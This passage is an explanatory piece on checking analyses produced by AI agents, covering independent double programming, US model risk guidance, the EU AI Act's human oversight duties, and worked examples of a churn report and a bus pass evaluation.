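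Clinical trials use a stricter check called independent double programming, in which two programmers work separately from the same specification and data, and a program compares their results value by value. The programmers then investigate every difference. This method is very good at finding coding errors, but it misses mistakes in the specification because both programmers will reproduce them. The international guideline on good clinical practice, revised in 2025, requires documented quality control of statistical programming but doesn't require double programming, so companies usually reserve it for the most important results. The method would lose much of its value if both programmers used the same agent.

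US bank regulators set out their approach to model risk in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea is effective challenge, which means that people who did not build a model, and who have the knowledge and authority to demand changes, should examine its assumptions and results. Banks should also keep a list of their models and monitor them in use. In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with a revised version that excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The revised version presumably still covers a conventional credit model that an agent helped to write, but it does not cover the agent.

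Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that a person can understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

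Most analysis falls outside all four regimes. A retailer can have an agent work out which shops lose money, then close three of them without anyone checking the query. A charity can analyse its own survey without such a check, and so can many academic researchers, whose peer reviewers often see only the paper. Other laws may apply to particular uses, such as accounting rules for a company's published figures, but nobody outside the retailer requires a second analyst to check an internal report.

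### A monthly report and a one-off evaluation

Suppose a subscription company has an agent report each month on churn, the share of customers who leave. A government department has an agent evaluate, once, whether free bus passes helped unemployed people find work. A sensible arrangement for each might look like this:

| | Monthly churn report | Bus pass evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the question and method | The head of customer data approves a definition of churn once | The department and its analyst agree a written plan before seeing results |
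| What gets checked | New data, totals and changes to the code | The agent's account of the data, the assumptions, the code and other reasonable methods |
| Who checks | A program, then an analyst if a check fails | A second analyst who has not seen the first result |
| When | Before each report goes out | Before the analysis, after it and before publication |
| Who answers for the result | The head of customer data | A named senior official |

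The churn report can rely heavily on automatic checks because its numbers have to add up. Say the company starts the month with 20,000 customers, 900 join and 600 leave, so it ends with 20,300 and churn is 3%. The billing system then introduces a new status for accounts that close after a failed payment, and the agent's query misses 120 of them. It reports 480 departures and churn of 2.4%, which looks like an improvement. But 20,000 + 900 − 480 is 20,420, and the billing system has only 20,300 paying customers, so the program holds the report until an analyst reviews it. The check works only if the final count comes from a separate source. If the agent counted the remaining customers with the same faulty filter, it would also get 20,420 and the check would pass.

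For analyses that are run repeatedly, the Government Analysis Function advises concentrating checks on version control and on the data and settings that change. Rechecking the whole of a monthly analysis each time would mostly mean checking the same code 12 times a year.

The bus pass evaluation can't be checked against a previous month or a total it must match. The people who applied for a pass may have been keener to find work than those who didn't, so even a correct calculation could count jobs they would have found anyway as an effect of the pass. The checks therefore have to begin with the data and the method. An official who ran the scheme reads the agent's account of the data and might point out that one region started three months late. The written plan, a form of preregistration, fixes the main comparison and how large an effect would count as success.

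The second analyst then gets the question and the data but not the agent's code, and works without an agent or with one built on a different model. Suppose the first analysis finds that the passes raised employment by 4 percentage points and the second finds 1. The two analysts trace the difference to a particular choice. If one of them made a mistake, they correct it, and if both choices are defensible, the report gives both figures. This might take several extra days, which the department can justify because it may fund the passes for years based on this one answer, and later employment figures won't show what would have happened without them.

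The first churn report deserves almost as much scrutiny as the evaluation. If the approved definition wrongly counts people on free trials as customers, every later report will repeat the mistake, and checking that the totals match will not reveal it.
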